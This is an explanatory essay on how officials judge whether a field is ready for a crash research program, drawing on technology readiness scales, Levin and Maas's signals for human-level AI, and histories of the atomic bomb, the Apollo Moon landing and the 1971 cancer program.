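Engineers have a standard scale for how developed a technology is. NASA introduced its technology readiness levels in the 1980s, with seven levels at first, according to the National Academies. *Technology Readiness Levels* (Mankins, 1995) sets out the nine-level version. At level 1, scientists have observed and reported the basic principles. At level 3, analysis and laboratory experiments have shown that the concept works, and at level 6, engineers have demonstrated a model or prototype in realistic conditions. At level 9, the equipment has flown on a successful mission.

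The scale was meant for planning space technology, and it rates "a particular technology", such as a radiator or a rocket engine. A crash program usually needs many technologies at once. Their average level is a poor guide to whether the program will succeed, because one missing part can hold up all the others. The scale also begins only after the basic discovery. Mankins expected ordinary scientific research programs to pay for the first two levels. The scale could not have scored nuclear physics for bomb technology in 1932, because no such technology existed.

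A third limitation is that the levels measure how far a technology has come, but not how hard the remaining work will be. Two devices can both be at level 3 even though one needs routine development and the other needs a discovery. *Research & Development Degree of Difficulty* (Mankins, 1998) proposed a second scale to measure this difficulty.

| Difficulty | Rough chance of success in a normal research effort | Recommended approach |
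|---|---|---|
| I | 99% | One approach, for a short time |
| II | 90% | One approach, begun early enough to try another if it fails |
| III | 80% | At least two approaches |
| IV | 50% | Several approaches |
| V | 10–20% | Basic research first, because success requires a fundamental breakthrough |

This second scale comes closer to measuring readiness. Up to level IV, a sponsor can offset greater difficulty by funding more approaches. Four independent approaches with a 50% chance each would give a 94% chance that at least one succeeds. At level V the advice changes, because approaches that all depend on the same missing breakthrough would fail together. The step from level IV to level V is roughly the step from an engineering bottleneck to a conceptual one, but Mankins provides no test for deciding which side of it a project is on. The percentages are also rough judgments, not based on a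 record of past projects.

### Signs that money would buy speed

In 2020, Levin and Maas directly addressed crash programs to build human-level AI and described three possibilities. They thought it most likely that the field still lacked basic ideas but would eventually become ready. Alternatively, researchers might already have the ideas, and developers would only need to scale up systems like GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, with more data and computing power. The third possibility was that everything depended on one last cheap insight, in which case the field would never be ready for a crash program.

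These scenarios can look much the same until the end, so Levin and Maas proposed six signals that would help to tell whether a field is approaching readiness. One is a roadmap, which requires a goal about as clear as exploding a bomb or landing on the Moon. Another is a production function, which is the economist's term for how a process's output depends on its inputs. For AI, this would be an estimate of how much performance improves with more training time, data or computing power. A government could use that estimate to decide how to divide its budget between hardware, algorithms and data collection.

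The third signal is capital intensity, the extent to which progress depends on equipment and software that money can buy. A large budget helps less when progress depends more on human insight, since hiring twice as many researchers does not reliably produce twice as many theoretical advances. The fourth is parallelism, which means that researchers can see several ways around a likely obstacle and can try them at the same time. A program that depends on a single speculative advance has no alternative if that advance fails. The fifth is feedback speed. A large budget helps more when researchers can test an approach quickly and try again, whereas a system that needs long training in the physical world slows the whole project.

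The last signal is the behavior of laboratories and governments that know more than they publish. A field is probably not ready if its leading scientists admit that they would not know how to spend a much larger budget. A laboratory that suddenly seeks and attracts far more funding has probably found a use for the money.

Levin and Maas relied heavily on this last signal when they judged that AI was not yet ready. In 2020 no AI laboratory had secured even several billion dollars a year, although five technology companies each had a research budget of over $10 billion and could have paid that much. Hardly any leading researchers claimed to have a complete engineering plan, and there were no credible rumors of a secret government program. Levin and Maas thought it unlikely that so many well-informed people had overlooked the opportunity.

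Technology companies' enormous capital spending shows that the signal has since changed completely. The missing ideas may have arrived after 2020. Or scaling may already have been workable in 2020 and most insiders were slow to see it, in which case a government that trusted their behavior would have missed the right time to start. The spending is also weaker evidence about human-level AI than it looks, because companies can profit from systems that fall well short of it.

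Insiders can also overstate a field's readiness. Companies copy their rivals, and scientists have an interest in saying that their field could use more money. An admission that they could *not* use it is much stronger evidence, because it goes against that interest. Levin and Maas accept that any of these actors may be mistaken and that all six signals are rather vague. They observe that if the criteria were exact, everyone would already know how close the field was.

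### The seven signs

The table at the end of this section combines these proposals into seven signs. It leaves out Weinberg's questions about merit, because whether a goal is worth reaching is separate from whether more money would bring it closer. It also leaves out the scientists' competence, since a crash program can often recruit from neighboring fields. It replaces a complete theory with a working core, which can be a theory or a prototype, such as an early vaccine. It combines Levin and Maas's production function and capital intensity into one sign, because expensive equipment helps only if somebody knows roughly what results it will bring.

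Their "feedback speed" becomes "fast and trustworthy feedback", because quick but misleading results would only send a large program in the wrong direction sooner. Such feedback is different from an agreed test of success, which concerns the final goal. For example, cancer doctors can agree on five-year survival as the test and still lack an early sign that predicts it.

Simply counting the signs would repeat the mistake in Bromley's scoring. A field without a working core may be missing its central idea, and quick experiments and enthusiastic insiders would not make up for that. A field that lacks only fast feedback might still suit a slower and more expensive program. The signs are hypotheses about what makes a crash program succeed, and they can only be tested against the historical record.

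| Sign | What an official would look for | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An agreed test of success | Experts who disagree about methods would still agree on whether the program had reached its goal | Sarewitz and Nelson's second rule; the clear goal that Levin and Maas require for a roadmap |
| 2. A working core, in theory or prototype, that already shows the effect | Somebody can demonstrate the effect on a small scale, or calculate it from a well-tested theory | Sarewitz and Nelson's first and third rules; a weaker form of the mature theory in Böhme, van den Daele and Krohn |
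| 3. Sub-problems that would jointly suffice | A list of tasks that would achieve the goal if researchers completed all of them | Levin and Maas, roadmapped sub-problems |
| 4. A known relation between spending and results | Past results that show what a larger budget would buy | Levin and Maas, production function and capital intensity |
| 5. Several independent routes past each obstacle | Alternatives that would not all fail for the same reason | Levin and Maas, parallelism; Mankins, on difficult projects |
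| 6. Fast and trustworthy feedback | Tests that show quickly, and correctly, whether an approach is working | Levin and Maas, feedback speed; Sarewitz and Nelson's second rule |
| 7. Informed insiders acting as if more money would help | Laboratories, companies or governments that know the field well and are committing their own money or staff | Levin and Maas, behavior of key actors |

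## How did officials judge that the atomic bomb and the Moon landing were within reach?

American officials committed to the atomic bomb and the Moon landing before anyone knew exactly how to achieve either. In late 1941 physicists did not know whether a bomb would need 2 kilograms of uranium or 100, and in May 1961 NASA had not decided how its astronauts would land. In both cases officials had to work out which gaps in knowledge could cause the program to fail and which they could safely leave for later.

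### From fission to the first bomb estimates

Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed talk of using atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933. The discovery of fission in December 1938 made the idea respectable but not urgent. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) reports that physicists in 1939 generally thought that if anyone made a weapon, it would be the next generation.

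Officials had good reasons to doubt that an atomic bomb was within reach. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other nuclei and start a chain reaction. But more than 99% of natural uranium is uranium-238, which absorbs most neutrons without splitting. By March 1940, American experiments had shown that the rare isotope uranium-235 was the one that split when slow neutrons hit it. A bomb needs fast neutrons, because a slow reaction would blow the metal apart before releasing much energy. Nobody had enough pure uranium-235 to measure how it behaved with fast neutrons. Gosling (2010) notes in *The Manhattan Project*, a history for the US Department of Energy, that a single separating instrument of that time would have needed 27,000 years to produce one gram.

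Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, England, went ahead without the measurement. In a memorandum of March 1940, they assumed that almost every neutron that hit a uranium-235 nucleus would split it, and so estimated the critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction, at about 600 grams. The true figure for a bare sphere is around 50 kilograms. The memorandum was still right on the main point, that a bomb of separated uranium-235 could be small enough for an aircraft to carry. The British government set up a group of scientists, code-named the MAUD Committee, to investigate the idea.

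In the United States the decision fell largely to Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the government's wartime research. He asked the National Academy of Sciences for a review, led by the physicist Arthur Compton. The resulting *Report of the Uranium Committee*, dated May 17, 1941, recommended six months of intensified work, followed by another review. The committee gave better than even odds that ordinary uranium, mixed with a material that slows neutrons, would sustain a chain reaction. A $174,000 experiment at Columbia University would show by July 1942 whether carbon could serve as that material. The committee wrote that bombs could "hardly be anticipated before 1945".

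This was sensible advice about reactors, but it did not tell Bush whether a bomb was possible. Gosling notes that the committee discussed bombs only in connection with slow neutrons. A second report, on July 11, reviewed the work from an engineering standpoint and again offered no immediate applications. Its one important new idea came from a memorandum by Ernest Lawrence, a physicist at Berkeley, who explained that a reactor could turn common uranium-238 into a new element, later named plutonium, which might itself be an explosive.

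A few days later Bush received a draft of the British report. According to the Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report*, the British had concluded that about 10 kilograms of uranium-235 would explode with fast neutrons, that an existing aircraft could carry the bomb, and that it could be ready in about two years. The critical mass was still calculated from poorly known numbers, and the bomb took four years. But British scientists whom Bush trusted had now said what the bomb would be made of and how to make the material.

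Bush took these findings to President Franklin Roosevelt on October 9, before Compton's committee had finished checking them. Roosevelt told him to move as fast as possible but to come back for permission before starting production, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. Bush could therefore find out more before the government had to commit most of the money.

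### Why a fifty-fold uncertainty was acceptable

Compton's committee delivered its third report on November 6, 1941, a month before the attack on Pearl Harbor. The committee said that a large enough mass of uranium-235 would explode, and that this was about as certain as an untested prediction could be (National Academy of Sciences, 1941). It estimated the required mass at 2 to 100 kilograms.

The range came mainly from one unmeasured quantity, the likelihood that a fast neutron would split a uranium-235 nucleus. The committee calculated the critical radius of a bare sphere as

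*R* = *k*√(*ℓ*ₜ*ℓ*f),

where *ℓ*ₜ is the average distance a neutron travels between collisions, *ℓ*f is the average distance it travels before causing fission, and *k* is about 1.73. Experiments on natural uranium allowed two interpretations. On one, fast neutrons split uranium-235 easily, the radius was 7 centimeters and the sphere weighed about 26 kilograms. On the other, fission was six times less likely, the radius was 21 centimeters and the sphere weighed 720 kilograms, because mass grows with the cube of the radius. A thick shield that bounced escaping neutrons back would divide either mass by about eight, giving roughly 3 or 90 kilograms. Allowing for errors in the other measurements widened the range a little further.

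The decision was the same whether the critical mass was 2 kilograms or 100. A bomber of the time could carry several tons, so it could lift the material for either bomb. A bigger critical mass would also mean a bigger explosion, so the extra uranium would not be wasted. The committee estimated that destroying Germany's main military and industrial targets would take a total of 1 to 10 tons of uranium-235, however many bombs were used. A plant making one kilogram a day, the size the committee used for most of its cost estimates, could supply a 100-kilogram bomb every hundred days. If the critical mass had been 10 tons, the same plant would have needed 27 years to fill one bomb, and the decision would have been no. Frisch and Peierls's successors therefore only had to rule out a critical mass of tons, which they could do.

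The estimates held up well. The committee had predicted that a bomb would release energy equal to 300 tons of TNT per kilogram of uranium. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium and released the energy of roughly 15,000 tons of TNT, or about 230 tons per kilogram.

The reactor route left much less room for error. It depended on the multiplication factor, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. A reactor works only if this number is above 1, so even 0.99 is too low. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's official account of the project, gives Fermi's best value in the fall of 1941 as about 0.87. Everyone expected purer materials and a better arrangement to raise it, but no one could promise that it would pass 1. By the end of the year, the theory of this slow-neutron reaction was almost complete, and the remaining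 doubt was about measured constants and the purity of materials. Emilio Segrè, a physicist on the project, later wrote that all the planning would have been useless if a few such constants had differed by a factor of two. The project therefore succeeded partly through luck, and its leaders could not have known in 1941 how much luck it would need.

### A cost estimate from a physicist

Bush had wanted engineers on the academy's committee to keep its estimates realistic. Compton recalled in a memoir that the engineers unanimously refused to estimate how long the bomb would take or what it would cost, because they did not have enough data. Compton thought the government could not act without at least a rough figure. He suggested three to five years and some hundreds of millions of dollars, and nobody objected.

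The written report was more optimistic than this recollection. It estimated that the work would take three or four years and cost $50 million to $100 million for the separation plant and about $30 million for everything else. The committee warned that these were "only the roughest estimates". For one type of plant, more than half the estimated cost was for pumps, and nobody had yet drawn a detailed layout.

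The project employed 125,000 people, according to Time magazine, and cost about $2 billion, at least fifteen times the total in the academy's report. The two largest separation plants, both at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, together cost about $1 billion, ten times the report's upper estimate for separation. But the report's time estimate was right. The first bomb exploded three years and eight months after the report.

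The war fixed the schedule, so when the work proved harder than expected, the project's leaders spent more money instead of taking more time.

Officials funded the atomic bomb in stages, and at each stage they knew more than at the one before. They committed $6,000 in February 1940. The November 1941 report recommended spending "some millions of dollars" immediately to build trial separators and measure the missing constants, and holding back any large sums until that work was done. By the end of 1942, Bush was asking for about $500 million. Officials would probably have gone ahead in 1941 even if Compton had put the cost at $2 billion, since the United States spent around $300 billion on the war, but they never had to make that decision.

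George Kistiakowsky, a chemist on the committee, also considered what a bomb would be worth. He assumed that one bomb would equal 4,000 tons of TNT. Dropping that much TNT would take 1,000 bomber flights, which he estimated would cost $50,000 each, including lost aircraft, crews and airfields. An atomic bomb that cost less than $50 million would therefore be cheaper than doing the same damage with conventional bombs. He was less sure that the two explosions would be equivalent, and thought the atomic one might do as little as a tenth of the damage.

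### Five routes to an explosive

No one knew in 1941 which method would produce enough explosive material in time. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 are chemically identical and differ in weight by just over 1%, so each method of separating them had to repeat a tiny effect many times or work on tiny amounts. Plutonium avoided that problem but required a working reactor, which nobody had built.

| Route | How it works | Judgment in 1940–41 | Outcome |
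|---|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | The lighter isotope passes through a porous barrier slightly faster | MAUD's choice; the academy's committee thought it adequate | Supplied partly enriched uranium in 1945 |
| Centrifuge | Spinning a gas pushes the heavier isotope outward | MAUD rejected it; the academy's committee thought it adequate, with its engineering further advanced | Officials dropped it in late 1942 |
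| Electromagnetic | A magnet bends the path of the lighter isotope more | MAUD rejected it; the academy's committee wanted it for laboratory samples | Did the final enrichment for the Hiroshima bomb |
| Liquid thermal diffusion | The lighter isotope collects near the hot wall of a pipe | MAUD and the American Uranium Committee both rejected it | The Army built a plant in 1944 to do the first stage |
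| Plutonium | A reactor makes it from uranium-238, and chemists extract it | MAUD rejected it; Lawrence urged it | Fueled the first test and the Nagasaki bomb |

The experts were much better at judging whether a bomb was possible than at choosing how to make one. Three of the four routes that the MAUD Committee rejected later supplied material for the bombs, and one of the two routes that the academy's committee called "definitely adequate" supplied none. A planner who relied only on either group's favorite route would have taken a serious risk.

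The academy's committee had favorites, but because time mattered so much, it wanted researchers to pursue every promising method until one was clearly ahead, and to begin engineering work on each before the laboratory work was finished. Economists at RAND later analyzed this strategy of rival attempts. The conditions for it were good because the methods faced different obstacles, and one could prove insurmountable without affecting the others. The main obstacle to gaseous diffusion was making a barrier that could survive a highly corrosive gas. Centrifuges needed tens of thousands of fast, reliable machines, and the plutonium route needed a multiplication factor above 1.

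By the spring of 1942 the centrifuge and gaseous diffusion were both in difficulty, and no method was clearly ahead. James Conant, a chemist and Bush's deputy, warned that pursuing all the methods might cost $500 million. He still favored doing so, because choosing one or two might mean choosing the slowest, and he feared that Germany was ahead.

The routes were also useful in combination. The academy's committee had noted that one method might suit the early stages of enrichment and another the later ones. In 1945 Oak Ridge ran its plants in sequence, with thermal diffusion feeding gaseous diffusion and gaseous diffusion feeding the electromagnetic plant.

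On December 2, 1942, Fermi's group in Chicago showed that the multiplication factor was high enough to sustain a chain reaction. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes a pile of 400 tons of graphite, 6 tons of uranium metal and 50 tons of uranium oxide that ran at a power of half a watt. Roosevelt approved the full production program on December 28. But the Army had taken charge of the project that summer and had already begun acquiring land at Oak Ridge, so the crash program had started before the experiment removed the largest scientific doubt about the plutonium route.

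Even then, much was still unknown. In 1942 General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer in charge, asked the Chicago scientists how much plutonium a bomb would need. *Groves on Making the Bomb*, an extract from his memoirs, describes his alarm on learning that their estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten. That uncertainty matters much more when designing a factory than when deciding whether to build one.

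### The plutonium crisis of 1944

The surprise that most threatened the project came more than a year after Roosevelt approved it. The simplest bomb design was a gun that fired one piece of explosive material into another, so that together they exceeded the critical mass. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, planned to use this design for both uranium and plutonium.

A gun takes time to bring the pieces together, and if a stray neutron starts the chain reaction too early, the bomb blows itself apart in a weak explosion, which physicists call a fizzle. Uranium releases some neutrons on its own, because some of its nuclei split spontaneously. The academy's committee had examined this danger in 1941 and calculated that, even on the worst assumption, a gun would have one or two ten-thousandths of a second to bring the pieces together, which was enough.

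The first plutonium samples, which researchers made in tiny amounts with a particle accelerator, seemed pure enough for a fast gun. But in the spring of 1944 Segrè's group at Los Alamos tested plutonium from a reactor and found a much higher rate of spontaneous fission. In a reactor, some of the plutonium-239 absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which splits spontaneously far more often. The production reactors being built at Hanford, in Washington State, would make the problem worse. No practical gun could be fast enough, and separating the two kinds of plutonium would be even harder than separating uranium, so the laboratory abandoned the plutonium gun in July 1944.

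The alternative was implosion, in which explosives surround a ball of plutonium and squeeze it from all sides within millionths of a second. Seth Neddermeyer, a physicist at Los Alamos, had worked on it with a small group since 1943, but many of his colleagues doubted that explosives could squeeze the plutonium evenly enough. In August 1944 the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, reorganized much of the staff to work on implosion. The staff fired large numbers of test charges around ordinary metal, developed shaped explosives that focused the blast, and invented detonators that fired almost simultaneously. They exploded a plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert on July 16, 1945.

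The crisis is the best evidence that a crash program can survive a fundamental surprise after it has started. But this surprise was relatively easy to recover from. The physicists immediately understood what the measurement meant because they already had a theory of fizzles. Neddermeyer's group had been exploring an alternative, implosion, for a year. The physicists could test the hardest part, squeezing the core evenly, many times without using any plutonium. And if implosion had failed, the uranium gun would still have worked. Los Alamos was so sure of the gun that the Air Force dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima without a full test first.

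Hanford's first large reactor started up in September 1944 but shut down on its own within hours, because fission was producing a form of xenon gas that strongly absorbed neutrons. DuPont, the chemical company that built the reactor, had insisted on adding about a third more fuel channels than the physicists had asked for. It had added this expensive safety margin without knowing what would go wrong. Filling the extra channels with fuel overcame the effect of the xenon.

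### Why Germany did not build a bomb

German scientists discovered fission, and the German army began supporting uranium research in 1939. Yet the German project had foundered by mid-1942 and never got beyond the laboratory, according to Atomic Archive. It had not produced a working reactor when the war ended.

Historians disagree about the reason. Thomas Powers, in *Heisenberg's War* (1993), argues that Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading physicist, deliberately discouraged officials from attempting a bomb. Paul Lawrence Rose, in *Heisenberg and the Nazi Atomic Bomb Project* (1998), argues that Heisenberg would have built one but misunderstood the physics and thought a bomb would need tons of uranium-235. Both draw on secret British recordings of captured German scientists in August 1945. After hearing of Hiroshima, Heisenberg first gave his colleagues an explanation that implied a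 critical mass of about a ton, then gave them a much better one about a week later. Rose takes the first explanation as a sign that Heisenberg had never understood the bomb, but a defender can point to how quickly he corrected it.

A third explanation is a decision by the German army in early 1942, which Mark Walker emphasizes in *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989). This explanation requires neither sabotage nor a blunder. An army report that February estimated the critical mass at 10 to 100 kilograms, which overlaps heavily with the academy's range. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that the physicists told him in 1942 to expect nothing for three or four years, which was also the academy's estimate. Speer assumed that the war would be over by then. By contrast, Compton had told Bush in his first report to plan for a struggle that might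 last "a decade or more".

If Walker is right, officials in the two countries heard similar technical forecasts but made opposite decisions because they had different deadlines and resources. This seems the most convincing account of the 1942 decision, though it doesn't establish what Heisenberg privately wanted. It also fits Speer's recollection that he offered the physicists more than they had requested and found that they could not use much more at that stage.

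Germany also had fewer routes open. Its physicists largely gave up on graphite for reactors after a measurement in 1941 suggested that it absorbed too many neutrons, probably because of impurities. They turned to heavy water, which came from one plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly attacked. Smyth reports that American graphite also contained enough boron to cause trouble, about one part in 500,000, but the Americans looked for purer supplies. Some historians doubt that the German measurement was decisive, because army officials seem to have known that purer graphite was possible and thought it too expensive.

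### What NASA had, and lacked, in May 1961

On May 25, 1961, President John Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. The United States had only 15 minutes of human spaceflight experience, from Alan Shepard's flight on May 5, and no American had yet orbited the Earth.

The Moon landing already had firm foundations in 1961. The equation relating a rocket's change in speed to its fuel had been in print since 1903, and astronomers could predict the Moon's position very precisely. Yuri Gagarin's flight in April had shown that a person could survive at least one orbit of the Earth. Rocketdyne, an American engine company, had been developing the F-1 engine since 1959, and a test version had already reached its intended thrust of about 1.5 million pounds. In February, an internal NASA group under the engineer George Low had concluded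 that a landing would require no invention or breakthrough.

Kennedy chose the Moon partly because it was hard. He had asked Vice President Johnson for a goal in space that the United States could reach first. In his reply, the letter calling for a tenfold jump in rocket performance, von Braun pointed out that the Soviet Union would also need a much bigger rocket to reach the Moon. A nearer goal, such as a small space station, would have favored the Soviet Union because it already had more powerful rockets.

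NASA still had to settle several questions on which the landing depended.

| Open question in May 1961 | How NASA settled it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Which landing method to use | Compared three methods and chose lunar-orbit rendezvous | July 1962 |
| Whether the F-1 engine would burn steadily | About 2,000 full-scale engine tests | By 1965 |
| Whether two spacecraft could meet and dock | Gemini 6 and 7 met in orbit; Gemini 8 docked with a target | December 1965; March 1966 |
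| Whether astronauts could stand two weeks of weightlessness | Gemini 7 stayed up for 14 days | December 1965 |
| Whether the Moon's surface would support a lander | Surveyor 1, a robot, landed softly | June 1966 |
| Whether a heat shield could survive a return from the Moon | Apollo 4 flew without a crew at close to that speed | November 1967 |

The landing method was the largest of these. In direct ascent, one enormous rocket would send a whole spacecraft to the Moon's surface and back. A second method was to assemble the spacecraft in Earth orbit from parts launched by smaller rockets. John Houbolt, an engineer at NASA's Langley laboratory in Virginia, pressed for a third, in which the main ship would stay in orbit around the Moon while a small lander went down and came back. This would save a lot of weight, because the lander would not have to carry the heat shield or the fuel for the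 journey home. But the two spacecraft would have to meet 240,000 miles from Earth, where a failure would strand the crew, and no one had yet achieved a rendezvous even in Earth orbit.

Many NASA engineers first thought the idea reckless. Von Braun, whose center had favored assembly in Earth orbit, accepted it in June 1962, and NASA announced its choice the following month. The president's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, kept objecting until the autumn. Kennedy had therefore committed the country to a landing more than a year before NASA knew what kind of spacecraft it was building. He could do so because all three methods relied on known physics and needed big engines, which engineers could keep developing in the meantime.

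The engine problem was closest to a scientific puzzle. In June 1962 an F-1 destroyed itself on the test stand when its burning fuel began to oscillate violently. Nobody had a theory good enough to predict which designs would be stable. For about three years, engineers set off small bombs inside running engines to provoke the oscillation, measured how quickly it died away, and changed the plate that sprayed in the fuel until the engine recovered every time. They never had a complete theory, but each test showed within seconds whether a design was better than the last.

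## Why did the crash programs against cancer and for thinking machines fall short?

The Moon landing of July 1969 convinced many Americans that money and central direction could solve other hard problems. Campaigners wanted the same method for cancer, and in the 1980s the governments of Japan and the United States each spent about ten years trying to build intelligent computers. All three efforts produced useful science or technology, but none led to a cure or a thinking machine. Their planners had task lists that looked like roadmaps, but completing every task would still not have achieved the goal.

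### The campaign for a cancer Moon shot

Mary Lasker, a New York philanthropist, had lobbied for medical research since the 1940s, and her husband died of cancer in 1952. In an essay on Lasker's campaign, Wallace writes that Lasker found a model for it in Apollo 11, which she watched on television, and in *Cure for Cancer*, a 1968 book in which the pharmacologist Solomon Garb proposed making a cure a national goal, as spaceflight had been. In December 1969 her Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer bought a full-page newspaper advertisement calling on President Richard Nixon to take responsibility for curing the disease. The committee hoped for a cure by 1976, the 200th anniversary of American independence.

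In April 1970 the Senate set up a panel on cancer, chaired by Benno Schmidt, an investment banker. Lasker largely chose its members, according to *Cancer Crusade* (Rettig, 1977), a history of the campaign. The panel recommended a new agency, independent of the NIH, whose legal mission would be "the conquest of cancer at the earliest possible time". It wanted the yearly budget of the National Cancer Institute, then part of the NIH, to rise from $230 million in 1971 to between $800 million and $1 billion by 1976. It also recommended drawing up a comprehensive national plan, so it was asking for the money before the plan existed.

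The panel argued that the discoveries of the 1960s had opened up far more promising lines of research than ever before, though it did not claim that scientists fully understood cancer. Doctors could also point to some real successes. Median survival for children with acute leukemia rose from four months before chemotherapy to three years in many clinics by the early 1970s. The share of cancer patients who lived five years after treatment rose from less than one in five in 1930 to one in three by the late 1950s. Yet the cancer death rate, adjusted for age, also rose from 112 per 100,000 people in 1930 to 130 in 1968, partly because of a dramatic increase in lung cancer among men. Senator Ralph Yarborough, who had sponsored the panel, complained that the government spent $410 per American on defense that year and 89 cents on cancer research.

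Chemotherapy, however, had helped most with certain cancers of the blood and lymph system. Solid tumors were much more common, and surgery was still the main treatment for them. One panel member said that the present belonged mainly to the surgeon, but that the "long-term future may belong to the immunologist and the geneticist". This forecast turned out to be good, but it gave little reason to expect a cure by 1976.

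In his State of the Union address in January 1971, Nixon asked for an extra $100 million to fight cancer and called for the kind of "concentrated effort that split the atom and took man to the moon" (National Cancer Institute, *National Cancer Act of 1971*).

### A Moon landing without Newton's laws

Much of the opposition concerned the proposed agency. James Shannon, a former director of the NIH, argued that nobody could keep medical research in balance if one disease had its own authority. Others feared that the agency would compete with the rest of medicine for money and talent.

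Sol Spiegelman, a researcher at Columbia University, told Time magazine in June 1971 that trying to cure cancer so soon could be compared to attempting a Moon landing "without knowing Newton's laws of motion". (Later retellings often have "laws of gravity".) The magazine's reporters agreed, writing that cancer researchers lacked the kind of basic knowledge behind the atomic bomb and the Moon rocket.

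The comparison is slightly too strong. Medicine can sometimes make progress without a theory, as it did with early vaccines, and the National Cancer Institute had been screening chemicals against tumors since 1955 without knowing why any of them should work. But screening had produced drugs for only a few cancers. Researchers could not explain why those drugs failed against most other cancers, or predict whether testing more chemicals would produce better results.

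Medical scientists had been having a similar argument since at least 1945. Rettig quotes a committee that advised the government that year on postwar research and wrote that "discovery cannot be achieved by directive." The committee recognized that a coordinated attack on one disease could work, as the wartime search for malaria drugs had. But it noted that penicillin had come from fundamental research, and it thought progress on cancer would probably come, perhaps unexpectedly, from discoveries in unrelated fields.

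The Senate voted 79 to 1 for a cancer program, and the House voted 350 to 5. The National Cancer Act, which Nixon signed on December 23, 1971, kept the National Cancer Institute inside the NIH but gave it special budget powers and let the president appoint its director. The critics therefore got part of what they wanted on organization, but they failed to persuade Congress that the field wasn't ready for a crash program.

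### The budget and the virus program

A shortage of money is not a good explanation for the failure to find a cure for cancer. The National Cancer Institute's budget rose from $180 million in 1970 to $378 million in 1972 and $815 million in 1977, nearly tripling after inflation. In cash terms it grew by about 24% a year, much faster than the NIH budget did during the doubling that strained American biomedical research around 2000. The institute received $762 million in 1976, close to the $800 million that the Senate panel had given as its lower figure. A defender could still say that nobody ever tried a true Manhattan Project for cancer, because the budget was only about 0.04% of GDP in 1977, a tenth of the share that the Manhattan Project and Apollo took at their peaks.

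The part of the effort that most resembled a crash program was already under way. The institute had started its Special Virus Cancer Program in 1964 with $10 million. *Special Virus-Cancer Program*, an article from the program's eighth year, describes how heavily the program used planning techniques from space and military projects. Managers drew a chart of linked tasks and decision points that led from finding a human cancer virus to controlling it, for instance with a vaccine. The idea was respectable because researchers knew that viruses caused tumors in chickens and rodents, and had recently linked a virus to Burkitt's lymphoma, a cancer common among children in parts of Africa. Vaccines had also just defeated polio.

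A review committee under Norton Zinder, a molecular biologist, harshly criticized how the program worked in practice. The Cancer Letter (1974), a newsletter, reported that the program's contract reviewers generally held generous contracts themselves. Until June 1973, contractors often sat on the committee that reviewed their own work. Such an arrangement is unlikely to produce independent attempts at a problem, because reviewers have a strong interest in the approach they already follow.

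The program ended in 1978 without identifying a human cancer virus, although it produced a good deal of basic biology, according to *Evidences Suggesting Involvement of Viruses in Oral Squamous Cell Carcinoma*. In 1980 researchers discovered a virus that causes a rare leukemia, and in 1983 they discovered two papillomaviruses that cause cervical cancer, according to the review *Viral oncogenesis in cancer*. A vaccine now protects against both papillomaviruses. But viruses cause only around a tenth of cancers worldwide, so completing every task on the managers' chart would still not have helped most cancer patients.

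### What was missing in 1971

In 1971 nobody knew which genes cause cancer, or even that most of them are altered versions of genes in every healthy cell. The crucial experiment came in 1976, from a group led by Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus in San Francisco. They were studying a virus that causes tumors in chickens, and they knew that some mutant strains had lost one gene, called *src*, and with it the ability to cause tumors. They made radioactive DNA copies of the normal virus's genes and removed every piece that matched the mutant, leaving only copies of *src*. These copies stuck to DNA from healthy chickens, which showed that the chickens already had a version of the gene. The virus must have picked it up from one of their ancestors.

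Biologists soon found many more such genes, now called oncogenes. They normally help control a cell's growth, but certain mutations make them drive the cell to keep dividing. Other genes restrain division, and cancer can follow when a cell loses them. A smoker's lung cancer and a virus-induced tumor in a chicken turned out to have related causes, which gave researchers specific proteins to target.

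In the history *Cancer Genes*, Vogt (2026), a co-author of the 1976 experiment, notes that several oncogenes from this line of research became the basis of successful drugs. Imatinib, for example, blocks the protein made by a gene that researchers first found in a mouse leukemia virus. It changed one form of leukemia from usually fatal to manageable, and American regulators approved it in 2001, thirty years after the National Cancer Act. A planner in 1971 could not have listed blocking this protein as a task, because nobody knew it existed.

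In *Working Together to End Cancer as We Know It*, a speech he gave as director of the National Cancer Institute, Sharpless (2021) called the Act visionary but naïve, because many of its backers had expected a cure within five to ten years. The American cancer death rate kept rising until the early 1990s. It has since fallen by about a third, which Sharpless attributed to better screening, less smoking and better treatment. Early detection and tobacco control did not require knowledge of oncogenes, so part of this decline could probably have come sooner. About 600,000 Americans still die of cancer each year, compared with 335,000 in 1971, though the population is now much larger and older.

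### Whether the Act built the science it needed

Defenders of the Act say it paid for the science that was lacking. Vincent DeVita, who directed the National Cancer Institute in the 1980s, said that it "supported basic research handsomely" and met every benchmark of its mandate. *Mission Possible?*, an article from the cancer hospital Memorial Sloan Kettering, points out that Bishop and Varmus made their discovery within ten years of the Act. It also quotes Schmidt, the Senate panel's chairman, recalling in 1995 that the panel had known all along that basic research would have to come first. The hospital and the institute both benefited from the money, which gives them a reason to defend the Act, and Schmidt was speaking 24 years later. But the budget figures confirm that the institute had far more to spend on research of every kind.

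It is harder to show that the Act caused the discoveries. Bishop and Varmus began working together in 1970. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, asked the American Cancer Society, a private charity, that same year to fund a method of joining DNA from different sources. That method became one of the main tools of modern cancer research. Both lines of work were under way before Nixon signed the Act, which probably sped them up but did not start them.

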